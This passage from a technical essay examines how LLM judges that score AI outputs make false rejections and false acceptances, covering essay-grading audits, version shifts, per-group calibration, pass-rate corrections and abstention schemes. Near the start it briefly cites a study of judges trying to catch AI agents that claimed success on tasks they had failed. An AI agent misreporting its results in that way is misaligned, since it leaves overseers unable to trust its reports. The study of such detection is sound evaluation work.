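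False alarms in code review can also do lasting harm, because developers may start to ignore the reviewer. OpenAI had to review code faster than people could, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the company prioritized correct comments, even if the reviewer missed some bugs. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments.

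Making a judge less strict doesn't help much if it still flags the wrong outputs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could find cases where an AI agent claimed success but had failed. When the strongest judge flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, it caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for random flagging.

When good outputs are the rare ones, a judge should avoid rejecting them, but false acceptances can also become expensive. Nie and colleagues consider a search for proofs in which experts check everything the judge accepts. For each valid proof that gets through, the number of proofs they must read is

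1 + (share invalid × false acceptance rate) / (share valid × (1 − false rejection rate)).

If 1% of proofs are valid, and the judge rejects 5% of the valid proofs and accepts 40% of the invalid ones, the experts must read about 43 proofs for each valid one. If the judge accepted only 20% of the invalid proofs, they would read about 22. The team still wouldn't want to get there by making the judge much stricter, because it might then reject the only valid proof of an important result.

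Strict settings make sense when a false acceptance does much more harm than a false rejection, as when nobody checks accepted outputs and rejected ones have an easy fallback. Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimous acceptance because a wrong database query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a rejected one goes to a person. Similarly, a system that solves mathematics problems can try again after a false rejection, but a false acceptance may end the search with a wrong proof.

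One product can therefore need different settings for different jobs. Rohlfs and colleagues say that rejecting an output only when every run rejects it suits their offline queue but would be inappropriate for front-line moderation, where a single lenient run could let a harmful message reach a student.

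## Does one threshold work across judges, versions and kinds of content?

A threshold fitted to one judge can be badly wrong for another judge that agrees with people just as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured such differences between judges in a pre-registered audit, whose hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English school essays.

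### One pass mark, twelve judges

Twelve LLM judges scored the same ENEM essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their averages differed by as much as 219 points. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The other ten judges all averaged below the human scores. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that picked a judge by its correlation would not have known how strict it was.

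The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and the dataset doesn't record who the markers were, so the gaps between judges are more certain than the gaps between judges and people. The English essays have a better human standard because two trained raters marked each one. In each of the four sets, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15–33%. All eleven judges scored below the humans on every set.

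Suppose a school's pass mark for ENEM essays is 600. If each judge differed from the human scores by a constant amount, the equivalent pass mark would be 630 for Llama 3.3, 544 for Sonnet 4.5 and 411 for Sonnet 4.6. The audit tested what happens if the school keeps the mark at 600. Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays an average of 148 points below the human scores. With this judge, 56% of all essays failed despite a passing human score, and 1% passed despite a failing one.

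Correcting Nova Lite by its average error on 100 human-scored essays cut wrongly failed essays to 10% of the total and raised wrongly passed ones to 16%. The judge was no longer strict overall, but it still misclassified 26% of essays because it disagreed with people about which essays were better. More human-scored essays would have helped little. Averaged over the judges, the root-mean-square error fell from 191 points without a correction to 167 with a correction based on 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

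The audit didn't support the hypothesis that correcting for strictness would change how the judges rank by agreement with people. The largest reversal was 0.029 on weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. The test could have missed smaller effects. Strictness clearly matters for a pass mark, but the audit doesn't show that it matters for choosing the judge that agrees best with people.

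Some essay judges are closer to human raters. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Gemini models' scores for Estonian trial exams tended to fall within the range of the human scores. But that range can be wide, so a judge could stay within it and still always score close to the stricter marker. In Estonia's actual upper secondary exam in 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third review because the first two scores differed by more than 30%.

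### When the provider updates the model

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider.

| Change of model | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. A school that had fitted a pass mark of 544 to Sonnet 4.5 would find it 133 points too high after the next update. The upgrade to MagicSchool's factual accuracy judge, described earlier, was a more extreme case. All the models ran on one hosted platform, so changes in how the platform served them may have caused part of the shifts.

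The audit also did not confirm "silent drift", the hypothesis that an update would change a judge's strictness but not its agreement with people. In four of the five pairs, agreement changed measurably too, rising in two and falling in two. A change in agreement in either direction can therefore warn a team that its judge has changed.

### Is one judge equally strict about everything?

A single judge can be much stricter about some qualities of a text than about others. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human raters. The table shows the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, on essays by English learners. The model received only the trait names and a scale from 1 to 5. The first four traits come from one dataset and the last three from another.

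| Trait | Average difference from human score | Labelled essays needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | −1.05 | 5 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 5 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 10 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 70–85 |
| Language | −0.50 | 10–20 |
| Organisation | −0.24 | 25–525 |
| Content | +0.18 | 95–100 |

The model scored grammar and conventions more than a point lower than the human raters did, but its cohesion scores were close to theirs. Kucia and colleagues suggest that people forgive errors of form when the message is clear. The prompt also didn't mention that the writers were learners, so the model may have scored them against a native speaker's standard.

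To find how many labels each bias required, the researchers started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero. If individual differences have a standard deviation of s and the average difference is b, this should take roughly

(1.96 × s / b)²

essays, so a bias half as large needs four times as many labels. With s at 0.7, a bias of 0.12 would take about 130.

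The lowest figures understate how many essays calibration needs. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first success makes a lucky early result more likely, and an interval based on five essays is unreliable. Detecting a bias also takes fewer essays than measuring it. Five essays may show that a judge is too strict on grammar, but not how much to correct it. With the same s, measuring any bias to within 0.1 points would take about 190 essays.

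The corrections also depend on the prompt. When the model received full descriptions of each score level, its bias on cohesion grew from −0.12 to −0.55, while its bias on content nearly disappeared. In one set of essays, the remaining bias on content was too small to detect even with all 6,508 essays.

A judge's strictness can also depend on the subject matter. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 customer-service conversations. GPT-5's scores, which were similar to GPT-4.1's on these metrics, differed from the human ones as follows:

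| Metric | Telecom, human | Telecom, GPT-5 | Retail, human | GPT-5, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Goal achieved despite speech-recognition errors | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| User experience | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 scored safety far lower than the human did in telecom and somewhat lower in retail, but it scored the other three metrics higher in both. The telecom gap may be partly due to cases such as locked SIM cards, where the safe action is to transfer the customer to a person. The judges sometimes credited the transfer and sometimes penalised the agent for not finishing the task.

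These numbers should be read with caution because the human column comes from only one of three annotators, and some of the annotators' recall scores exceed 1, which shouldn't be possible. The other two annotators also gave high safety scores in telecom (at least 0.79), so that gap doesn't depend on one person. But the three annotators' average goal achievement scores for one set of telecom conversations were 0.06, 0.27 and 0.13, so a correction fitted to one annotator would be wrong for another.

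### Closing the gap with both errors still there

Suppose a judge is too strict on informal text and too lenient on polished text. It scores 1,000 outputs of each kind, and people accept 700 of each. Among informal outputs, the mean score is 1.2 for those people accept and −0.8 for those they reject. Polished outputs of the same quality score 1.6 points higher, so their means are 2.8 and 0.8. Scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

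| Threshold | Good informal rejected | Bad informal accepted | Good polished rejected | Bad polished accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 for both | 433 | 3 | 68 | 73 | −21 points |
| 0.59 for both | 190 | 25 | 9 | 175 | 0 |
| −0.08 informal, 1.52 polished | 70 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 0 |

Lowering the common threshold from 1.50 to 0.59 closes the gap. But the judge still rejects 27% of the good informal outputs, and it now accepts 58% of the bad polished ones. No common threshold can fix both, because informal text needs a lower threshold and polished text needs a higher one. Separate thresholds reduce total errors from 399 to 282.

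### Separate offsets

The simplest remedy is to estimate the judge's average error on each kind of content and subtract it from the score. In the example, adding 1.6 points to the score of every informal output would have the same effect as using separate thresholds. But estimating each correction requires labelled outputs. If each takes 100, a team with three judges and four kinds of content needs 1,200 labelled outputs, or 400 if all three judges can score the same ones.

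An offset also assumes that the judge is equally strict with weak and strong work. In the ENEM data, judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the marker underrated. A check using the English essays' second rater showed the same pattern in two of the four sets, no pattern in the third and the opposite pattern in the fourth.

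A straight line can correct for this because it stretches the scores as well as shifting them. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava propose fitting a separate line for each metric. They expect this to work better in retail than in telecom, because GPT-5's averages for the ten metrics correlated with the human averages at 0.94 in retail and 0.59 in telecom. But those correlations don't establish that retail would do better, since a separate line can make any metric's average match the human one. Whether the correction works depends on how well the judge can tell better conversations from worse ones on the same metric, which they didn't report.

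### Modelling what shifts the judge

Instead of sorting outputs into groups, a team can model how their features affect the judge. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that features such as length also move the judge's score. With h for the human score, j for the judge's and x for a feature,

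j = β × h + γ × x.

Here β stretches or compresses the scale, and γ is the effect of the feature on the judge relative to people. Rearranging gives h = (j − γ × x) / β. For a yes/no judge, j is the log-odds of a yes, and the probability that people accept the output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(α − h)),

where α is the human threshold. Suppose that β is 1, α is 0, x is 1 for informal text and 0 otherwise, and γ is −1. If the judge gives an informal output a 50% chance of being acceptable, then j is 0, h is 1 and the corrected probability is 73%. A polished output with the same score stays at 50%.

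An ordinary logistic regression on the human labels estimates α, β and γ. The yes/no version without features is the same as Platt scaling, but adding features can also change which of two outputs ranks higher.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges, on ratings of single answers and on choices between two answers. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, it improved on the raw judges in accuracy, calibration and the fit of the predicted probabilities. Adding features sometimes helped, but most of the gain came without them.

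The features were more useful for diagnosis. Compared with people, all six judges undervalued long answers, which contradicts the usual complaint that LLM judges favour length. On Chatbot Arena they also undervalued creative, engaging answers and overvalued bold text. These are associations, since nobody varied the features while holding the rest of the answer fixed. Leaving out a feature can also distort the estimates for the others.

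### Calibration within groups

A judge can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group. Suppose people accept 70% of the outputs that a judge scores 0.7, but 90% of the informal ones and 50% of the polished ones. If the harm from each kind of error means that the judge should accept only outputs that people are at least 80% likely to accept, it will reject every output it scores 0.7, including the informal ones that it should accept.

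Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each group too. For every group and every band of scores, the average of

human label − judge's score

must be close to zero, where the label is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A typical algorithm looks for a group and band where the average is too far from zero, adjusts those scores, and repeats until none is left. The groups can overlap, so one output might count as informal, long and medical.

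*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that choose between two answers. Its method, CaLLM, gives the algorithm the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the two texts, so it can find groups that nobody has defined in advance. On five datasets, CaLLM reduced the worst group error by a median of 64% for groups based on the order of the answers, 60% for those based on length and 46% for those based on whether the answers came from the judge's own model family. The best reductions among the other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

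CaLLM needs many more labels than a single offset does. The datasets had between 709 and 73,900 labelled pairs, and the method trained on four-fifths of each at a time. The remaining error linked to answer order was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest, although the datasets differed in more than size. Telling the algorithm which groups to check reduced the errors further, by an average of 32% for length.

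The method may not protect a group that is missing from the calibration data. A team that labelled only informal and polished English would have no evidence about how its judge treats translated text, and the correction could make those scores worse. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges this limit but doesn't measure how much protection is lost. It also leaves judges of single outputs to future work, so its gains may not carry over to accept-or-reject decisions.

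### Are judges built for calibration still biased?

Typed decision models, such as Jev, return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Their developers promote them as cheap judges, and some also claim that the probabilities are calibrated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave eight such models pairs of answers and then added a cue that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a fake citation. In another test, they broke the better answer's reasoning, which should change the verdict. They counted a model as biased on a test if it clearly reacted wrongly to more than 5% of prompts, beyond the changes that occurred when they repeated the same prompt.

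Every model was biased on three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answer less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop.

Better-calibrated models weren't necessarily less biased. Perplexity Decider was among the best-calibrated models on everyday questions, but when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, 26% of its verdicts changed beyond chance. The figure for Qwen3.8-27B, the language model it was built from, was 6%. Calibration on ordinary prompts is an average, so it can hide large errors on prompts with a particular cue, as it can with errors on informal text.

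The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased overall, though a typical one cost 37 times as much. Showing a decision model the two answers in both orders and averaging the results removes its position bias but doubles the price. Lukassen and colleagues tested only choices between two answers, so their results don't show whether these models are too strict with single outputs.

### Has the judge changed, or the work?

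Suppose the acceptance rate of Judge A, from the first section, falls from 52% to 40%. The outputs may have got worse. If the judge still falsely rejects 30% of good outputs and falsely accepts 10% of bad ones, the share of good outputs is now

(0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.50,

down from 0.70. Or the outputs may be as good as before and the judge stricter, with a false rejection rate of 47%. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two.

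If only prevalence has changed, the team can keep its estimates of the error rates but has to update the probabilities. To do this, it multiplies the odds that an output is acceptable by the new ratio of good to bad outputs and divides by the old one. For example, an output with an 80% chance of being acceptable has odds of 4. If the share of good outputs falls from 70% to 50%, the odds fall to 4 × (1 / 2.33), or about 1.7, which is a 63% chance. The cost-based threshold therefore rises, as in the earlier worked example, but the team can find it without new labels.

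If the judge has changed, the team needs a new sweep. It can detect the change without human labels by having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of outputs. In the essay audit, comparing old and new scores on 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays. The team does need human scores to correct the new version's scores. Calibrating both Sonnet versions on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline to an average of 0.1 points, although a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points.

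A fixed set can't reveal a change in the mix of content. Suppose informal text grows from half of the outputs to 80% in the earlier example with a common threshold of 0.59. The judge's false rejection rate rises from 14% to 22% and its false acceptance rate falls from 33% to 18%, even though neither the judge nor the share of bad outputs has changed. If the team knows the error rates for each kind of text, it can reweight them by the new mix. Otherwise, it has to label a sample of its current outputs.

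## What can be done without moving the threshold?

Labelling the evidence, testing proposed fixes and repairing the rubric can reduce the number of false rejections the judge makes, as earlier sections described. Two other remedies leave the judge unchanged. One is to correct its pass rate for its known errors, which is enough for a team that only wants to know how many outputs are acceptable. A team that has to act on each output can instead accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and have people decide the rest.

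### Correcting the pass rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a screening test misses some infections and flags some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable outputs it accepts (1 minus the false rejection rate), and its specificity, which is the share of unacceptable outputs it rejects (1 minus the false acceptance rate).

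With g for the true share of acceptable outputs, the correction starts from the same equation as the one for student feedback:

observed rate = sensitivity × g + (1 − specificity) × (1 − g).

Solving for g gives

g = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge of fire-safety answers had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. If it passed 50% of a new set of answers, the corrected pass rate would be 0.468 / 0.818, or about 57%. The correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so of every 100 answers in the new set, the judge would still reject about 9 that people would accept.

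The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, determines how far the correction can be trusted. Judge B from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so its J is zero. It passes 70% of any set, good or bad, so its pass rate contains no information about the set's quality and can't be corrected.

A small J is nearly as bad, because a small error in the judge's estimated sensitivity can greatly change the corrected rate. The typical judge of student feedback had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.25, so its J was 0.21. If it passed 94% of comments, the corrected rate would be 90%, but if its sensitivity were 0.94 instead, the corrected rate would be 100%. The same 0.02 drop in sensitivity for the fire-safety judge moves the corrected rate only from 57% to 59%. A strict judge that rarely accepts bad work is therefore much easier to correct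 than a lenient one that accepts most of it.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge has graded a limited number of outputs and because people have labelled a limited number. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of outputs graded only by the judge, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

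[p(1 − p)/n + g² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − g)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

If people label 200 random fire-safety answers and the judge grades another 1,000, the 95% margin of error on the 57% is about 6.3 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would still be about 5.0 points, because its error rates would still be estimated from only 200 labels.

Nearly all of that remaining uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, so a team with a strict judge gains most by labelling more acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten outputs of each kind in a pilot, then using a formula to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. Here the formula would give roughly two acceptable outputs for every unacceptable one. However, a team can't tell which outputs are acceptable until it labels them, and choosing them by the judge's verdict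 would distort the estimated error rates unless the team reweighted the results.

In a simulated test, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

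Correcting the judge's estimate is not always more precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. The judge helps in the fire-safety example, where the 200 labels alone would give a wider margin of 6.9 points. But if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even in the most favourable case, when half of the outputs are good. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, including Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

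A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. One version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

human rate on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on new outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs).

The factor λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero, leaving only the human average, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more precise for yes/no verdicts.

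The older Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage in that it still works if the new outputs are better or worse than the labelled ones. Suppose people accept 80% of the calibration set and 40% of the new outputs, and the fire-safety judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 69% of the first set and 36% of the second. Setting λ = 1 amounts to adding the 11-point difference between people and the judge on the calibration set, which gives 47% for the new outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 40%.

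### Can a strict judge certify a low failure rate?

Sometimes a team needs to show only that a system fails less often than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on true failures into a limit on the judge's rejections. With α for the highest acceptable failure rate, the judge's expected rejection rate at that limit is

false rejection rate + (specificity − false rejection rate) × α.

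For the fire-safety judge and a limit of 10%, this rejection rate is 23.2%. The test then subtracts a safety margin for the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate and in both error rates, so that a system at the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing. With 10,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so a system passes only if the judge rejects fewer than about 19.1% of its outputs.

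A system with a true failure rate of 5% would meet this standard only about half the time. It would pass roughly 80% of the time if the team ignored the judge and tested the 200 human labels directly. When failures are rare, most outputs are good, so the uncertainty about how many of them the judge wrongly rejects is larger than the number of real failures. A strict judge that is useful for estimating a middling pass rate can therefore be worse than no judge for certifying a low failure rate.

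Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. It did better than using the human labels alone when the judge was good, but tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than both. All the practical methods fell well short of a test given the judge's exact error rates. The 5% limit on wrongful passes is approximate, because the proof includes an extra error term that shrinks as the samples grow.

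With few human labels, a team can restrict its estimates of the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. On real datasets, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying the method separately to outputs on which the judge was more and less confident lowered it by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

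Using a 75% interval introduces some bias, because the interval will miss the true value fairly often. In a simplified version where the team fixes the error rates in advance, a wrong value causes a bias that more data can't remove. If 5% of outputs are bad, a mistake in the assumed false rejection rate distorts the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the false acceptance rate. A team that assumes its judge is less strict than it really is will overestimate how often the system fails.

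### When the error rates don't carry over

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge rejects good outputs and accepts bad ones at the same rates on new outputs as on the calibration set, though the share of good outputs may change. A team comparing several systems may be tempted to measure these error rates on one system and reuse them for the others, but the rates may differ between systems.

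Fiedler tested this shortcut with two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
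| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and both of its intervals clearly excluded the true value. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, than at grading Qwen, with 0.38 and 0.53. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the overconfidence but left the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead.

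The warning signs were less clear in mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, J was moderate for both, and the differences in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every system and the difference between systems, but that requires labelling outputs from each system, which loses much of the shortcut's saving.

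A judge's errors can also change with the prompt that produced the outputs. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then varied the follow-up prompt. A scorer partly based on an LLM checked the responses for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false rejection rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt conditions. Each condition had only 48 responses, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The reference labels came from another LLM, so the study measures disagreement between models, not strictness relative to people.

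A larger comparison on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. The scorer flagged 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. The difference in the reference labels was 2.3 points, which could have been chance. For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried correcting the scorer's results for each condition using that condition's error rates. The estimated difference was 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the correction was far less informative than labelling the matched responses directly.

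*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes that evaluators label a small sample from each new system and test whether the average difference between those labels and the calibrated scores is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or don't report an absolute score. In the paper's trial, which used GPT-5 in place of human raters, the calibration worked for three ordinary variants of a chatbot but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the calibrated scores.

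### Letting the judge abstain

None of these corrections helps a customer whose good answer the judge has blocked. For individual decisions, a judge can abstain when it is uncertain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does this for factual answers in three steps:

1. The judge says whether the answer is correct, using only what it already knows. If its uncertainty is below a first limit, the verdict stands.
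2. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. If its uncertainty is now below a second limit, the new verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, the judge abstains and the case goes to a person.

If p is the probability that the judge gives to "correct", the uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

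To set the two limits, the system tries pairs of values on labelled cases. For each pair, it counts the verdicts that would stand and the mistakes among them, then calculates a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. For example, with 20 mistakes in 200 verdicts, the bound is about 14%, so that pair would meet a target of 15% but not one of 10%. Among the pairs that meet the target, the system picks the one that lets the most verdicts stand.

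For any pair of limits fixed in advance, there is a 95% chance that the true error rate among the cases the judge decides is no higher than the calculated bound. This holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and the judge and the model writing the answers stay the same. The guarantee does not extend to individual verdicts or to cases the judge leaves undecided.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B judging answers by Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the share of cases decided, then the error rate among those cases.

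| Questions | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21%, 4% wrong | 78%, 9% wrong | 100%, 14% wrong |
| PopQA | 19%, 2% wrong | 89%, 9% wrong | 100%, 12% wrong |
| HotpotQA | 2%, 2% wrong | 26%, 8% wrong | 86%, 18% wrong |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5%, 5% wrong | 81%, 18% wrong |

The measured errors stayed within every target, but the share of answers that people would have to review varied widely. At a 10% error target, it was 11% for PopQA and 95% for Natural Questions. Another model, rather than people, supplied the "true" labels by comparing answers with reference answers, and nobody reviewed the cases on which the judge abstained.

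The guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because the system searches through many pairs of limits and may pick one that did well by luck. A stricter version corrects for this, but it decides far fewer cases. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a target of 20%, the share decided fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. At a target of 10%, it was at most 1% on any of the four datasets. The stricter version is far too cautious, according to the paper, and the simpler one did meet its targets in practice.

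On HotpotQA, most of the gain from a second attempt with web search apparently came from the new prompt, although the paper credits the search results. At the 20% target, Qwen3-8B decided 5% of cases without a second attempt, 57% with the second prompt but no search results, and 74% with both. A team should therefore test a second prompt alone before paying for retrieval.

The same idea works for judges that choose between two answers. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among the choices a judge makes. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) has the judge return both answers when it is unsure, and these can then be passed to a person.

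### A limit on errors isn't a limit on false rejections

A judge can meet a target for total errors and still be extremely strict. Suppose it decides 1,000 cases, of which 200 are acceptable. If it rejects 100 of those 200 and makes no other mistakes, its total error rate is 10%, which meets a 10% target, but its false rejection rate is 50%.

A team that cares about false rejections has to limit them separately. It can measure the share of human-accepted outputs that the judge confidently rejects and choose an uncertainty limit that keeps this share below, say, 5%, much as Nie and colleagues did with votes on mathematical proofs. It may need a second limit for false acceptances.

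If a judge's errors nearly all go in one direction, a simpler option is to have experts review only the verdicts in that direction, which requires no measure of uncertainty. In the original fire-safety study, the judge rejected about 38 of every 100 answers. About 11 of those rejections were wrong, compared with about 1 of the 62 acceptances. By reviewing only the rejections, experts would read about 38% of the answers and correct more than 90% of the judge's mistakes.

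If reviewing every rejection is too expensive, people can review only the ones the judge is unsure about, but the judge may not be unsure when it is wrong. In the restaurant experiment, Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. With a judge like that, people would still have to review nearly every rejection to keep false rejections under a strict limit.
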